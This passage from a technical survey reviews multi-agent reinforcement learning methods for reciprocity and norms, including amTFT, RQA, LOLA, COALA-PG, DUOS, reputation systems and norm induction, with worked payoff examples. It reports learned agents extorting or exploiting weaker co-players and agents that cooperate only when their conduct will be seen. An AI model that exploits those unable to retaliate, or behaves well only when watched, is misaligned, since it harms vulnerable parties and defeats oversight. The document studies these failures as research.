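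In practice, the agent learns two pairs of policies by self-play: a cooperative pair, trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish pair, trained on each player's own reward. During the real game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and does the following:

1. It compares the partner's move with the one that the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place.
2. If the two differ, it simulates many continuations from each move, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained by deviating.
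3. It adds this gain to a running balance.
4. When the balance passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than α times the balance, where α is greater than 1. Then it clears the balance and cooperates again.

Suppose the partner gains 1 point by stealing a coin and loses 0.1 points, compared with cooperation, for each turn that both agents act selfishly. With α = 2, the punishment has to last more than 20 turns. The agent then cooperates again whatever the partner did during the punishment, whereas tit-for-tat waits for the partner to cooperate first.

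Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with pure cooperation, pure selfishness and a grim strategy that turns selfish for good as soon as the partner departs from the expected move. The scores in Coins were:

| Agent | Agent's score with a copy of itself | Agent's score against a selfish partner | Partner's score if it cooperates | Partner's score if it is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
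| Selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |

An agent gains 41 points by being selfish toward the cooperative agent but loses 33 by being selfish toward amTFT. The grim strategy behaves almost exactly like a selfish one because two agents that learned separately to cooperate may take different routes to their own coins, and it treats any such difference as betrayal. amTFT ignores these differences because the partner gains nothing from them.

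In Coins, a selfish learner learned to cooperate when it trained against a fixed amTFT agent, but learned to steal when it trained against a pure cooperator. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this in Pong, where their training algorithm was unstable with the required settings.

Coins suits the method unusually well. A theft takes effect immediately, so short simulations are enough, and there is only one sensible way to cooperate. In a game where either of two players could do the cleaning, the agent might punish a partner for choosing a different but equally good division of labour. The method also needs the partner's rewards, both to train the cooperative policy and to calculate the partner's gains, and a copy of the environment for the simulations. A learned value function can replace the simulations, but cooperative players never steal coins, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had to train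 it separately on uncooperative play, and it still worked less well.

The method deters greed but doesn't deter spite, because the ledger records what the partner gained and not what the agent lost. A partner that harmed the agent at some cost to itself would build up no debt, and could even reduce an existing one.

### Judging a partner by results

The same two researchers proposed a cheaper rule in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*. The agent looks only at its own reward so far. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and turns selfish when the average falls below it:

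T = (1 − α) × (average with a cooperator) + α × (average with a defector)

If the agent earns 2 per turn with a cooperator and 1 with a defector, α = 0.05 gives a threshold of 1.95. In a game of limited length, the agent may earn less than average through bad luck even with a cooperative partner, so it replaces the 2 with a low figure from simulated cooperative games, such as the worst tenth.

This agent doesn't need to see what its partner does. In a game called Fishery, two agents on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1, but those that swim across mature and are worth 3, so cooperating means letting the young ones go. The agent stopped cooperating with partners that caught everything and kept cooperating with those that did not. A partner that has lost the agent's goodwill can regain it by bringing the agent extra reward, which the researchers compare to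 giving flowers as an apology.

The consequentialist agent works less well when luck affects its rewards. In the researchers' version of Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A partner of the consequentialist agent did 3.3 points better by cooperating than by being selfish, and with amTFT the advantage was 2.6. The researchers then changed the penalty to a 10% chance of losing 20, which is the same on average. In games of 1,000 steps, a partner of the consequentialist agent then did 5.7 points better by being selfish, because it could often score several times before the agent lost anything. With amTFT, which calculates expected effects, cooperating was still better by 2.5.

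An agent that judges by results will also blame people for bad luck. If someone splits money by rolling a die that usually gives an equal split, and the roll comes out badly, the consequentialist agent treats that person as a defector. The researchers note that people do much the same in experiments, which may make the rule easier for people to understand but does not make it fair. The agent also still needs shared rewards, because it learns its cooperative policy from the sum of both players' rewards.

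### The co-player's place in the agent's own Q-function

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA) does not use the co-player's rewards, even in training. Morri and colleagues start with an agent that learns Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ), its own expected return when it takes action aᵢ and the co-player takes aⱼ in state s. The agent also learns to predict how the co-player would respond to each of the agent's possible actions. One network condenses the history of play into a short summary of the co-player's behaviour, and another predicts the response, γ(aᵢ), from this summary, the state and the agent's candidate action. Training penalises inaccurate predictions and sudden changes in the summary.

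The agent then constructs two new value functions:

Q_C = Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + w Q(s, γ(aᵢ), aᵢ)

Q_D = Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) − w Q(s, γ(aᵢ), aᵢ)

The last term, with the two actions swapped, is the return the agent would expect if it had made the co-player's predicted move and the co-player had made the agent's. This applies the golden rule's exchange of places to actions instead of positions on a map, so the designer doesn't have to write code for a swapped state. The agent learns a cooperative policy from Q_C and a defecting policy from Q_D, and may use a different weight w for each.

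The Prisoner's Dilemma that Morri and colleagues use pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. Taking these payoffs as the Q-values and setting w to 1 gives:

| Predicted response | Agent's move | Own payoff | Payoff in the co-player's place | Q_C | Q_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
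| Cooperate | Defect | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating scores 2 higher than defecting under Q_C, whether the agent expects its co-player to cooperate or defect. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates even with a co-player that is certain to defect, as the utilitarian agents of Tennant and colleagues did. Under Q_D, defecting scores 4 higher in both cases.

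The method requires only that both players rank the outcomes in the same order, which is enough if the designer can choose the weight w freely. With the payoffs above, cooperation is better for any w over 1/3. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 4, w would have to exceed 4/3. In one test by Morri and colleagues, one player got 7 from mutual cooperation and −4 from being exploited. The other player, judging by its own payoffs, would think that defecting reduced this player's payoff by 3 points, when it actually reduced it by 11. The pair still learned to cooperate, because each player only had to judge correctly whether its action helped or harmed the other.

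### A tally that triggers punishment

To avoid exploitation, the agent keeps a running tally G, which starts at zero and changes after each move by the co-player:

G ← max(0, G + δ)

Here δ is the value the agent would have expected if the co-player had followed the agent's cooperative policy, minus the agent's value given what the co-player actually did. When G passes a threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for K steps. It then resets G to zero and cooperates again.

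Both values come from Q_C, but the swapped term in Q_C does not depend on the co-player's actual move, so it cancels. The tally therefore measures only the agent's own loss. As a result, RQA does not need the co-player's rewards, and its tally includes spite, which amTFT's ledger would leave out.

Suppose the cooperative policy cooperates 90% of the time, the threshold is 5, and facing a cooperator rather than a defector is worth 3 points. A defection adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the tally, and a cooperative move subtracts 0.3. Two defections in a row bring the tally to 5.4 and trigger punishment, while nine cooperative moves cancel a single defection. A co-player could therefore defect once in every ten rounds, gaining a point each time, without being punished. If the cooperative policy never defected, cooperative moves would subtract nothing, and isolated mistakes would add up until the agent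 punished them. How readily the agent forgives thus depends on how imperfect its own cooperation is, which is an odd basis for a norm.

A short punishment is enough to deter persistent defection in this game. The co-player gains 1 point each time the agent tolerates a defection and loses 2 in each round of punishment, when both players defect. If two defections trigger it, two rounds of punishment make defecting a losing strategy.

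### Results against a selfish learner

Morri and colleagues paired RQA agents with an ordinary PPO learner, which failed to cooperate with copies of itself. They also used a Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gains an extra 2 and the other loses 2. The table shows the players' combined rewards. The switching agent in the last column learned both of its policies during play.

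| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with RQA that always cooperates | PPO with RQA that switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| CleanUp-Lite | – | 14 | 18 | 16 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent that always cooperated got 0.7 on average while the selfish learner got 3.7. With switching, the total was 5.99 out of a possible 6, so the selfish learner must have been cooperating almost all the time. The rise from 2 to 5.99 somewhat overstates the effect of reciprocity, since an agent that always cooperated already raised the total to 4.4. But that increase left the cooperator worse off, and switching also stopped the exploitation. Agents that had learned both policies in advance did about as well in the first two games and better in the Traveler's Dilemma, with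 a total of 19.3.

CleanUp-Lite is a small version of Clean Up for two players, who can also zap each other out of action for five rounds. The agent that always cooperated scored higher (18 ± 5) than the one that switched (16 ± 2), but with such wide margins and only five runs, the order could be chance. The number of attacks is more informative. RQA agents that always cooperated attempted about 11,000 zaps during training with one another and 31,000 with a PPO learner, while the switching agent attempted 60,000.

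The minus sign in Q_D explains why. With a weight of 1, an agent that follows Q_D will give up nearly a point of its own to take a point from the co-player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst it can do is defect, but in a game with a weapon it will attack, and a player that has just been zapped can't clean the river. amTFT punishes by acting selfishly, which in a trading relationship could just mean ceasing to trade. For a designer who wants a moral prior, withdrawing cooperation seems a much safer punishment than doing harm.

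Morri and colleagues think that switching helps less when the main difficulty is coordination. A selfish player in CleanUp-Lite may fail to clean because it has never discovered that cleaning produces apples, and punishment doesn't teach it that.

### Clear or graded responses

Switching between cooperating and punishing gives a selfish learner a clearer signal than graded matching, which did worse than amTFT in Coins. Eccles and colleagues suggest that their imitators might do better by matching the extremes of the innovator's recent behavior instead of a running total that gives less weight to older actions.

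The drawback of switching is that the designer must define full cooperation and full defection. This is simple in Coins, but in Clean Up an agent that cleans for half as long as its co-players is neither a cooperator nor a defector. A switching agent must either tolerate it completely or punish it as though it had done nothing, whereas an imitator would clean about half as much. Axelrod recommends a quick but moderate response. An imitator's response is moderate, but a switching agent with a threshold waits and then responds with full force.

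Switching probably works better when cooperation is easy to define and the co-player is a selfish learner that needs a strong incentive to cooperate. Graded matching suits games where conduct varies continuously, especially if the agent often misjudges that conduct, because a small misjudgement then makes its response only slightly unfair.

### Retaliation after a mistake

Tit-for-tat performs poorly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another mistake happens. That second mistake can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long game with any rate of error, the four combinations of moves become equally common. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social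 dilemmas* notes that this is no better than two players would average by choosing at random.

When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves in the second tournament, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The variant that had often come second, which has a rule for breaking out of alternating defections, fell to tenth place but still finished above tit-for-tat. They add that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many entrants would have prepared for errors if the rules had included them. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) attributes tit-for-tat's weakness to a lack of generosity and contrition. Tit-for-tat answers every defection with another, even when the other player was justly punishing it for an earlier defection.

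Generous tit-for-tat overlooks some defections at random. If two such players each overlook a third of defections, an accidental defection leads to only two retaliations on average. With Axelrod's payoffs, a third is the most they can overlook without making occasional defection worthwhile. A single deliberate defection gains the co-player 2 points, but the co-player then loses an expected 2/3 × 3 = 2 points to retaliation in the next round. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers faster, since both players defect once after the accident and then cooperate. But a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every other round against a player that always defects.

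Thresholds protect switching agents from small misreadings, but two of them can still get stuck punishing each other. Suppose two defections trigger five rounds of punishment, and agent A begins a punishment by mistake. Agent B tolerates two defections and then begins its own five rounds, which end two rounds after A's. By then A is cooperating again, sees B defect twice and starts another punishment. Each agent defects in five rounds out of every seven and averages about 1.6 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Morri and colleagues, instead of 3. The RQA experiments do not show whether this happens, because the switching agent played only against PPO learners. Two amTFT agents scored 63 in Coins where two pure cooperators scored 68, so false alarms lowered the score there but did not ruin cooperation.

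The same arithmetic suggests making the punishment shorter than the run of defections that would provoke a copy of the agent. If five defections trigger three rounds of punishment, a defector gains 5 points and loses 6, so defecting still leaves it worse off. A copy that suffers three undeserved rounds of punishment stays below its own threshold of five and keeps cooperating. However, the agent has to tolerate five defections before it punishes, which goes against Axelrod's advice to respond quickly.

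A more thorough remedy is to infer why the co-player defected. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) presents the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that keeps a probability for each motive a co-player might have. It values a co-player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the co-player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. This belief starts at 0.5, with the rest divided among the alternatives, for example 0.25 for a selfish player and 0.25 for an altruist.

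Take a game in which players take turns to decide whether to pay 1 so that the other receives 3. A Bayesian Reciprocator gives if its belief is above 1/3. Suppose that one action in ten goes wrong, and that Bob fails to give by accident:

1. Alice's belief that Bob is a reciprocator falls from 0.5 to 0.17, so she doesn't give either.
2. Bob knows that a reciprocator in Alice's position would have refused, so her refusal doesn't count against her. His belief about her rises to 0.64, because an altruist would probably have given. He gives.
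3. A selfish player would probably not have given, so Alice's belief returns to 0.5, and she gives too.

The feud ends after a single retaliation. If Alice had refused without provocation, Bob's belief would have fallen to 0.17, even though her action was the same. Neither tit-for-tat nor a tally of losses can distinguish retaliation from an unprovoked refusal.

In simulated evolution, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and similar strategies under most of the conditions that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried, and it sustained cooperation at higher error rates. However, it needs to know everyone's payoffs and the possible motives. Bob can also excuse Alice only because he knows what she saw. In populations where players judged one another by observation, the strategy coped worse when players misperceived actions than when they made mistakes that everyone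 could see. A robot with faulty sensors would misperceive actions, and its co-player might not know there was anything to excuse.

### Why only two players

amTFT, consequentialist conditional cooperation and RQA are all designs for two players. Morri and colleagues restrict themselves to this case because a defection then has only one possible author, and the punishment falls on no one else.

Neither is true in a larger group. In a five-player game of Clean Up, an agent that judges by its own reward can tell that apples are scarce but not who has stopped cleaning. Even if it identifies that player, it cannot stop cleaning for that player alone. The other three lose apples too, and if they are also switching agents, their tallies against the punishing agent rise. One player who stops cleaning could therefore make cooperation collapse across the group, even if no one else meant to defect.

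The agent could avoid this by punishing only one player, for instance by firing a beam in Harvest or withholding a gift as LASE does. But the rise in attacks in CleanUp-Lite suggests that giving a punishing policy a weapon is risky. In a larger group, each attack that hits the wrong player also gives someone else a reason to retaliate.

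## Letting agents learn reciprocity and norms from others

Agents that use tit-for-tat or methods derived from it reciprocate because a designer built reciprocity in. Another approach is to train agents so that they learn the norm themselves, either because reciprocating increases their reward or because they adopt the norms of a group. The designer then has less need to define cooperation or set a moral weight. However, such agents may treat others well only when doing so increases their reward, or may adopt whatever the group does.

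### Anticipating how a co-player will learn

An ordinary learner treats its co-player as a fixed part of the environment, even when the co-player is learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, dropped this assumption. Their method, LOLA, maximises the return that the agent can expect after the co-player's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' policy parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, the agent adjusts θ₁ in the direction

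∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

An ordinary learner follows only ∂V₁/∂θ₁. The added term multiplies the co-player's learning step size, η, by how much the agent gains when the co-player's policy changes, and by how much the agent's own policy affects the direction of that change.

Suppose that in every round two players each decide whether to pay 1 so that the other receives 3. The co-player gives with probability q. The agent copies the co-player's previous move with probability k and otherwise gives nothing, so it gives with probability kq. The average payoffs per round are

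V₁ = 3q − kq

V₂ = 3kq − q

An ordinary learner lowers k because raising it changes the learner's own reward at a rate of −q. LOLA adds η × (3 − k) × 3 to this rate, because a higher k makes giving more attractive to the co-player. With q = 0.5, k = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the total is −0.5 + 0.84 = 0.34, so the agent copies more often. Once k passes 1/3, the co-player gains by giving, and q starts to rise.

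In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting and averaged a reward of about −2 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play roughly tit-for-tat without being programmed to. An agent facing an ordinary learner also earned more by switching to LOLA, so even a self-interested agent has a reason to use it.

In its basic form, LOLA needs the co-player's policy parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also had agents estimate the co-player's policy from its behaviour, and cooperation still emerged in a grid game. Later methods relax these requirements in other ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes one that influences a co-player's learning without explicitly modelling the co-player. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents another that acts on the co-player's beliefs instead of its parameters. In games with hidden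 roles, the method's results depended heavily on the quality of the agent's value estimates.

### From extortion to cooperation

In the gift example, the agent earns the most by copying only a little over a third of the co-player's gifts. If both players always give, each earns 2 per round. If the agent copies 40% of the gifts (k = 0.4), the co-player still does slightly better by giving, but it earns only 0.2 per round while the agent earns 2.6. Game theorists call it extortion when one player makes cooperation just worthwhile for the other and keeps most of the gain.

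In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that agents that take account of their co-players' learning extort ordinary learners. Their algorithm, COALA-PG, gives the agent a record of many successive episodes, so the agent can observe how the co-player's behaviour changes without knowing its parameters or learning rule. A co-player usually learns from a batch of episodes played in parallel, so one action barely affects the co-player's next update, but that update affects every later episode in the batch. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with the later returns from the whole batch.

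When two extorting agents met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and extortion turned into mutual cooperation. However, a group of only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. Cooperation was robust in mixed groups, even though the COALA-PG agents had no label showing which type they were facing. Ordinary learners gave them an incentive to stop defecting, because an ordinary learner can be led to cooperate, and other learning-aware agents gave them an incentive to stop extorting.

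This also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its co-player as an ordinary learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. Two LOLA agents cooperate when each looks only a few learning steps ahead, because the modeled learner stays close to the real co-player. If they look many steps ahead, each tries to extort the other and both earn little.

In CleanUp-Lite, the COALA-PG agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and less zapping. This arrangement was unfair, but the ordinary learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by older methods. Pairs of COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly.

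*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used standard reinforcement learning to produce cooperation. Its agents are sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game before each move. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed strategy drawn at random. To do well, it had to work out what kind of partner it had within a 100-round game and adapt. Adapting made it vulnerable to extortion, much as an ordinary learner is, and the learning agents eventually cooperated with one another.

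The researchers tested each step separately. An agent trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to extort it, and two extorting agents trained together became more cooperative. When they told agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents ended up defecting. All these results come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is unclear whether a variety of partners would be enough to produce cooperation in a game like Clean Up.

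In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) trained a network, DUOS, to produce an agent's policy updates using only the agent's own payoffs and the games it has played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary learner paired with DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. The ordinary learner cooperated because DUOS kept changing its policy. When the researchers replayed the games with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

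Self-interest alone may not explain why DUOS cooperates with its copies, because when copies met in training, each received credit for the average of the two players' returns, which amounts to a social preference. Its success didn't extend to Coins, where the learned rule behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning and did not influence the co-player's learning in any special way.

### Partners who may or may not be friends

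In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) earlier made agents uncertain about their partners by changing the rewards during training. In each training episode, Baker divided the agents into random teams and gave teammates random shares of one another's rewards. An agent might get 70% of its own reward and 30% of its partner's, while an agent on its own kept everything it earned. Each agent saw only a noisy reading of these shares. For testing, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, restoring the original selfish game.

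In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets −2. If an agent receives a share w of its partner's reward and keeps 1 − w of its own, cooperating earns it more reward in a single round when w is above 1/3, whatever the partner does. An agent that is unsure of w can learn about it from its partner's behaviour, because a partner that cooperates has probably seen signs that the two are teammates. It is therefore sensible for an agent to copy its partner, even if it only maximises reward.

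Agents trained only on their own rewards ended up defecting. Baker's agents cooperated with copies of themselves in the original game, and they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity appeared sooner when agents had noisier readings of how rewards were shared. It never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and the readings were exact.

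Baker also tested whether agents would respond to a partner's treatment of others. Three agents took turns playing in pairs, with the one left out watching. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, when it met a partner it had never played. The agent usually defected against a partner it had seen always defect and cooperated with one it had seen always cooperate. Agents did less well at telling a partner with whom they had built up goodwill from a habitual defector. They favoured the friendly partner, but far from reliably.

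These agents had no social preference when Baker tested them, but they did in many of their training episodes. That preference always meant sharing rewards, never gaining from a partner's loss, so the designer still supplied a moral prior through the training environment.

### Reputation among strangers

Baker's watching agents show indirect reciprocity, which means treating a co-player according to how it has treated third parties. It can sustain cooperation among agents that rarely meet twice, but they need a way to pass on information and a rule for judging what they hear. The simplest rule, image scoring, counts every refusal to help as bad, even a refusal to help a known defector. Two other rules from evolutionary game theory also consider who asked for help:

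| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped someone in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused someone in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped someone in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused someone in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study how a selfish agent can learn to live under such rules. In their donation game, a donor chooses an amount between 0 and 1 to give. Each unit costs the donor c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor, which later partners can see. The agent learns how much to give and what ratings to publish, and its only reward is its own payoff.

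Generosity pays in this game only through other agents, and the payoff arrives late. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to detect that effect by trial and error. The reciprocity gradient calculates it instead. The agent trains networks to predict how each co-player gives and rates, using only public behaviour, and then works backwards through these networks from its future income to its present gift. Along the shortest path, the benefit of giving slightly more is

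b × (effect of the gift on the agent's rating) × (effect of that rating on a later gift)

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, a full gift raises the agent's rating by 0.5, and a later partner gives 0.4 more for each extra point of rating. Each later meeting then returns 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the agent needs two such meetings to get back more than the 1 it gave up. The gift also affects the agent's return through longer paths, because the agent's ratings of others affect how they treat third parties, and so on. A single backward pass through the simulated episode adds up the effects along all these paths.

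In the hardest test, the agent played with one partner that never gave anything and another that gave more when both its own reputation and the agent's were high. The agent had to give selectively and raise the second partner's reputation by rating it well. It earned 99% of a reference payoff based on full cooperation. Agents trained with two strong comparison methods, one of which used reputation as an intrinsic reward, learned to give almost nothing. In groups of 5 to 30 agents that followed stern judging, the reciprocity gradient still reached 93–95% of the reference.

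Lin and colleagues fixed the co-players' behaviour in advance, so the norm already existed and the agent only had to find its best response. Their results show that a selfish agent can fit into a reciprocal society, but not that selfish agents would create one.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, had ten agents learn a rating rule together with a way of acting on it. Their method, COOPER, trains the agents on the game's own rewards plus a term that pulls each agent's ratings towards its neighbours' average. In the donation game, groups of these agents cooperated, while ordinary PPO agents defected. The improvement in Coins was moderate.

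COOPER also did better than a method that multiplies each reward by a factor that rises with the agent's reputation. Song and colleagues explain that this factor can backfire because it also multiplies losses, so the agents with the best reputations receive the largest penalty for an unreturned favour. If an unreturned gift has a reward of −0.1 before scaling, an agent with the best possible reputation loses the full 0.1, but one with a neutral reputation loses only 0.05.

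The rules that COOPER agents developed can look strange. In groups where everyone was connected, agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate after mutual defection, which is close to the reverse of tit-for-tat. A cooperative group can evidently have a norm that its designers would not have chosen and might struggle to explain.

### Inferring the rules of a group

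A newcomer to a group that already has norms can try to work out what they are. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this from a list of 68 possible rules. The agents live in a world that combines an orchard, a river that needs cleaning and private plots of land. A learner starts by giving each rule a 5% chance of being in force. After watching another agent act, it updates each rule separately:

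new belief in rule ∝ (probability of the action if the rule holds) × (old belief in rule)

It gets these probabilities by planning what an agent would do under the rule. It also assumes that everyone follows the same rules, so it can combine evidence from different agents. In the main learning experiment, it obeys a rule once its belief in that rule reaches 95%.

Take two rules from the list. Rule A forbids picking apples on someone else's land, and Rule B forbids picking an apple with fewer than three others around it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent next to an apple picks it 80% of the time if no rule applies and 10% of the time if a rule forbids it. The learner then sees agents pass by four apples, one after another, all on other people's land and all with plenty of apples around them. Each time, the odds of Rule A rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, while Rule B predicts nothing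 unusual:

| Apples left alone | Belief in Rule A | Belief in Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | 52% | 5% |
| 3 | 83% | 5% |
| 4 | 96% | 5% |

The learner now obeys Rule A. If it then saw someone pick such an apple, the odds would fall by a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and its belief would drop to 73%.

Updating each rule separately keeps the calculation manageable but causes errors. Suppose an agent leaves the fifth apple alone when it is on someone else's land and also has few others around it. Rule A already explains this, so a full calculation over both rules would raise the belief in Rule B only to 5.2%. The separate update raises it to 19%, and a few more such observations would give the learner a strong belief in a rule that no agent follows.

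In the experiments, a learner watched three agents that followed five rules. Within 300 steps it had learned most of them, whereas methods without explicit rules need millions of steps. By the end it had found 83% of the rules in force, but only 32% of the rules it inferred were real. For example, it sometimes inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the others kept the river clean and it had never seen anyone move in such conditions. It also failed to learn a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner, probably because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

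Groups that followed the five rules earned more in total and kept more of their orchards alive. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice. A rule against picking apples from thin patches survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river died out even with lifespans of 600. Each duty applied only to agents in a particular role, so novices saw few examples, and those agents often abandoned the duty halfway.

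Finally, three learners started with no rules to copy. They tried out possible rules, treated one another's experiments as evidence and eventually agreed on some. Many of the agreed rules were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. These agents lose reward whenever they break a rule they believe in, so they have a reason to keep a useless rule once they agree on it.

### Learning what the group punishes

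An agent can't tell a rule from a habit just by watching what others do, but punishment is a more direct sign of disapproval. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents punish one another by zapping, and gave all of them a public record of who had punished whom and who could have punished another agent but didn't. Each agent trained a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish what it saw. The agent received an intrinsic reward for punishing when the classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it didn't.

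In one game, agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so all the agents gain by agreeing on one colour. They disagree about which, because half get double reward from red berries and half from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. With the classifier, groups were more likely to settle on one colour, and their total return rose. They punished no less than before, so the gain came from punishing different behaviour.

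Some of these groups settled on blue, a colour that no agent preferred. If a few agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforce it. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to human norms, which can be arbitrary and can also discriminate unfairly. These agents would learn to enforce a discriminatory norm as readily as a fair one, because their intrinsic reward depends only on agreement with the group.

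The researchers had to stop training the classifier after a fixed period. In a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean, groups whose classifiers kept learning lost most of their early gains. This may be because successful punishment removes the examples the classifier learns from. Freezing the classifier avoids this problem, but also preserves any mistaken judgements it formed early in training.

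### When agents would still need a moral prior

Agents learn reciprocity only if the other player, or someone who has heard about the encounter, can respond later. In the gift example, an agent that will never meet its co-player again gains nothing by copying the co-player's gifts, and LOLA's extra term disappears. Reputation can partly replace repeated meetings. When Lin and colleagues let each pair meet only once, their agent's payoff fell from 99% to 79% of the reference. The agent still gave selectively, but it now rated everyone the same.

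An agent that cooperates only to protect its reputation has no reason to cooperate when nobody will find out what it did. Song and colleagues' agents cooperated much less without gossip, and not at all when they had gossip but could not use their own experience. When Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn only from punishments they had seen themselves, the agents' groups earned more than groups of ordinary learners but less than groups with a public record.

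The greatest weakness of this approach is that agents can exploit partners who have less power over them. DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself, which could influence it in return, but exploited a learner that could not. In a Prisoner's Dilemma version of Lin and colleagues' experiment, the agent defected against partners in good standing to collect the highest payoff. Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent in a group that included two unconditional cooperators. It cooperated slightly less with them than with partners who would have retaliated. It did not exploit them fully, because other agents would have found out and its reputation would have suffered.

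Reputation can protect those who cannot defend themselves if others care how an agent treats them. A cat cannot rate a robot, and it poses no further threat once the robot has driven it away. A robot that had learned only to reciprocate would spare the cat if someone, such as the owner, was likely to notice and punish the harm. But someone in the group would still have to care about the cat for reasons other than reciprocity.

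Several of these methods build in such a concern, or at least a social motive. Baker's agents shared rewards during training, and DUOS received credit for its copy's returns. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan penalised agents for breaking rules they believed in, and Vinitsky and colleagues rewarded theirs for punishing as the group does. LOLA, COALA-PG, the reciprocity gradient and the agents of Weis and colleagues relied on self-interest, and all of them could learn to exploit some partners.

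A designer who cares only about the agent's own score may not mind if it exploits ordinary learners. DUOS won Lee and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, while the Reciprocators, which have a built-in reward for repaying favours and injuries, scored 0.16 on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. But that ranking counts points gained by exploiting an ordinary learner as success.

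Designers could also combine the two approaches, for instance by giving a rule-inferring agent a strong initial belief that harming animals is forbidden. This belief would weaken quickly if the agent saw others harm animals. With the illustrative figures from the apple example, each violation the agent sees divides the odds by 8, so two violations reduce a belief of 95% to 23%. A fixed penalty in the reward would stay the same however many violations the agent saw.

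## Moral rewards for language-model agents

An agent in a gridworld usually begins training with no knowledge of the world. A large language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict text in which people keep promises, cheat, forgive and argue about who was in the right, and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful and harmless. It therefore tends to treat others in certain ways before a designer adds a moral reward, which can only shift those tendencies.

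Designers often train such a model with PPO and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, because otherwise it may lose other abilities, such as writing coherent sentences. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/λ)

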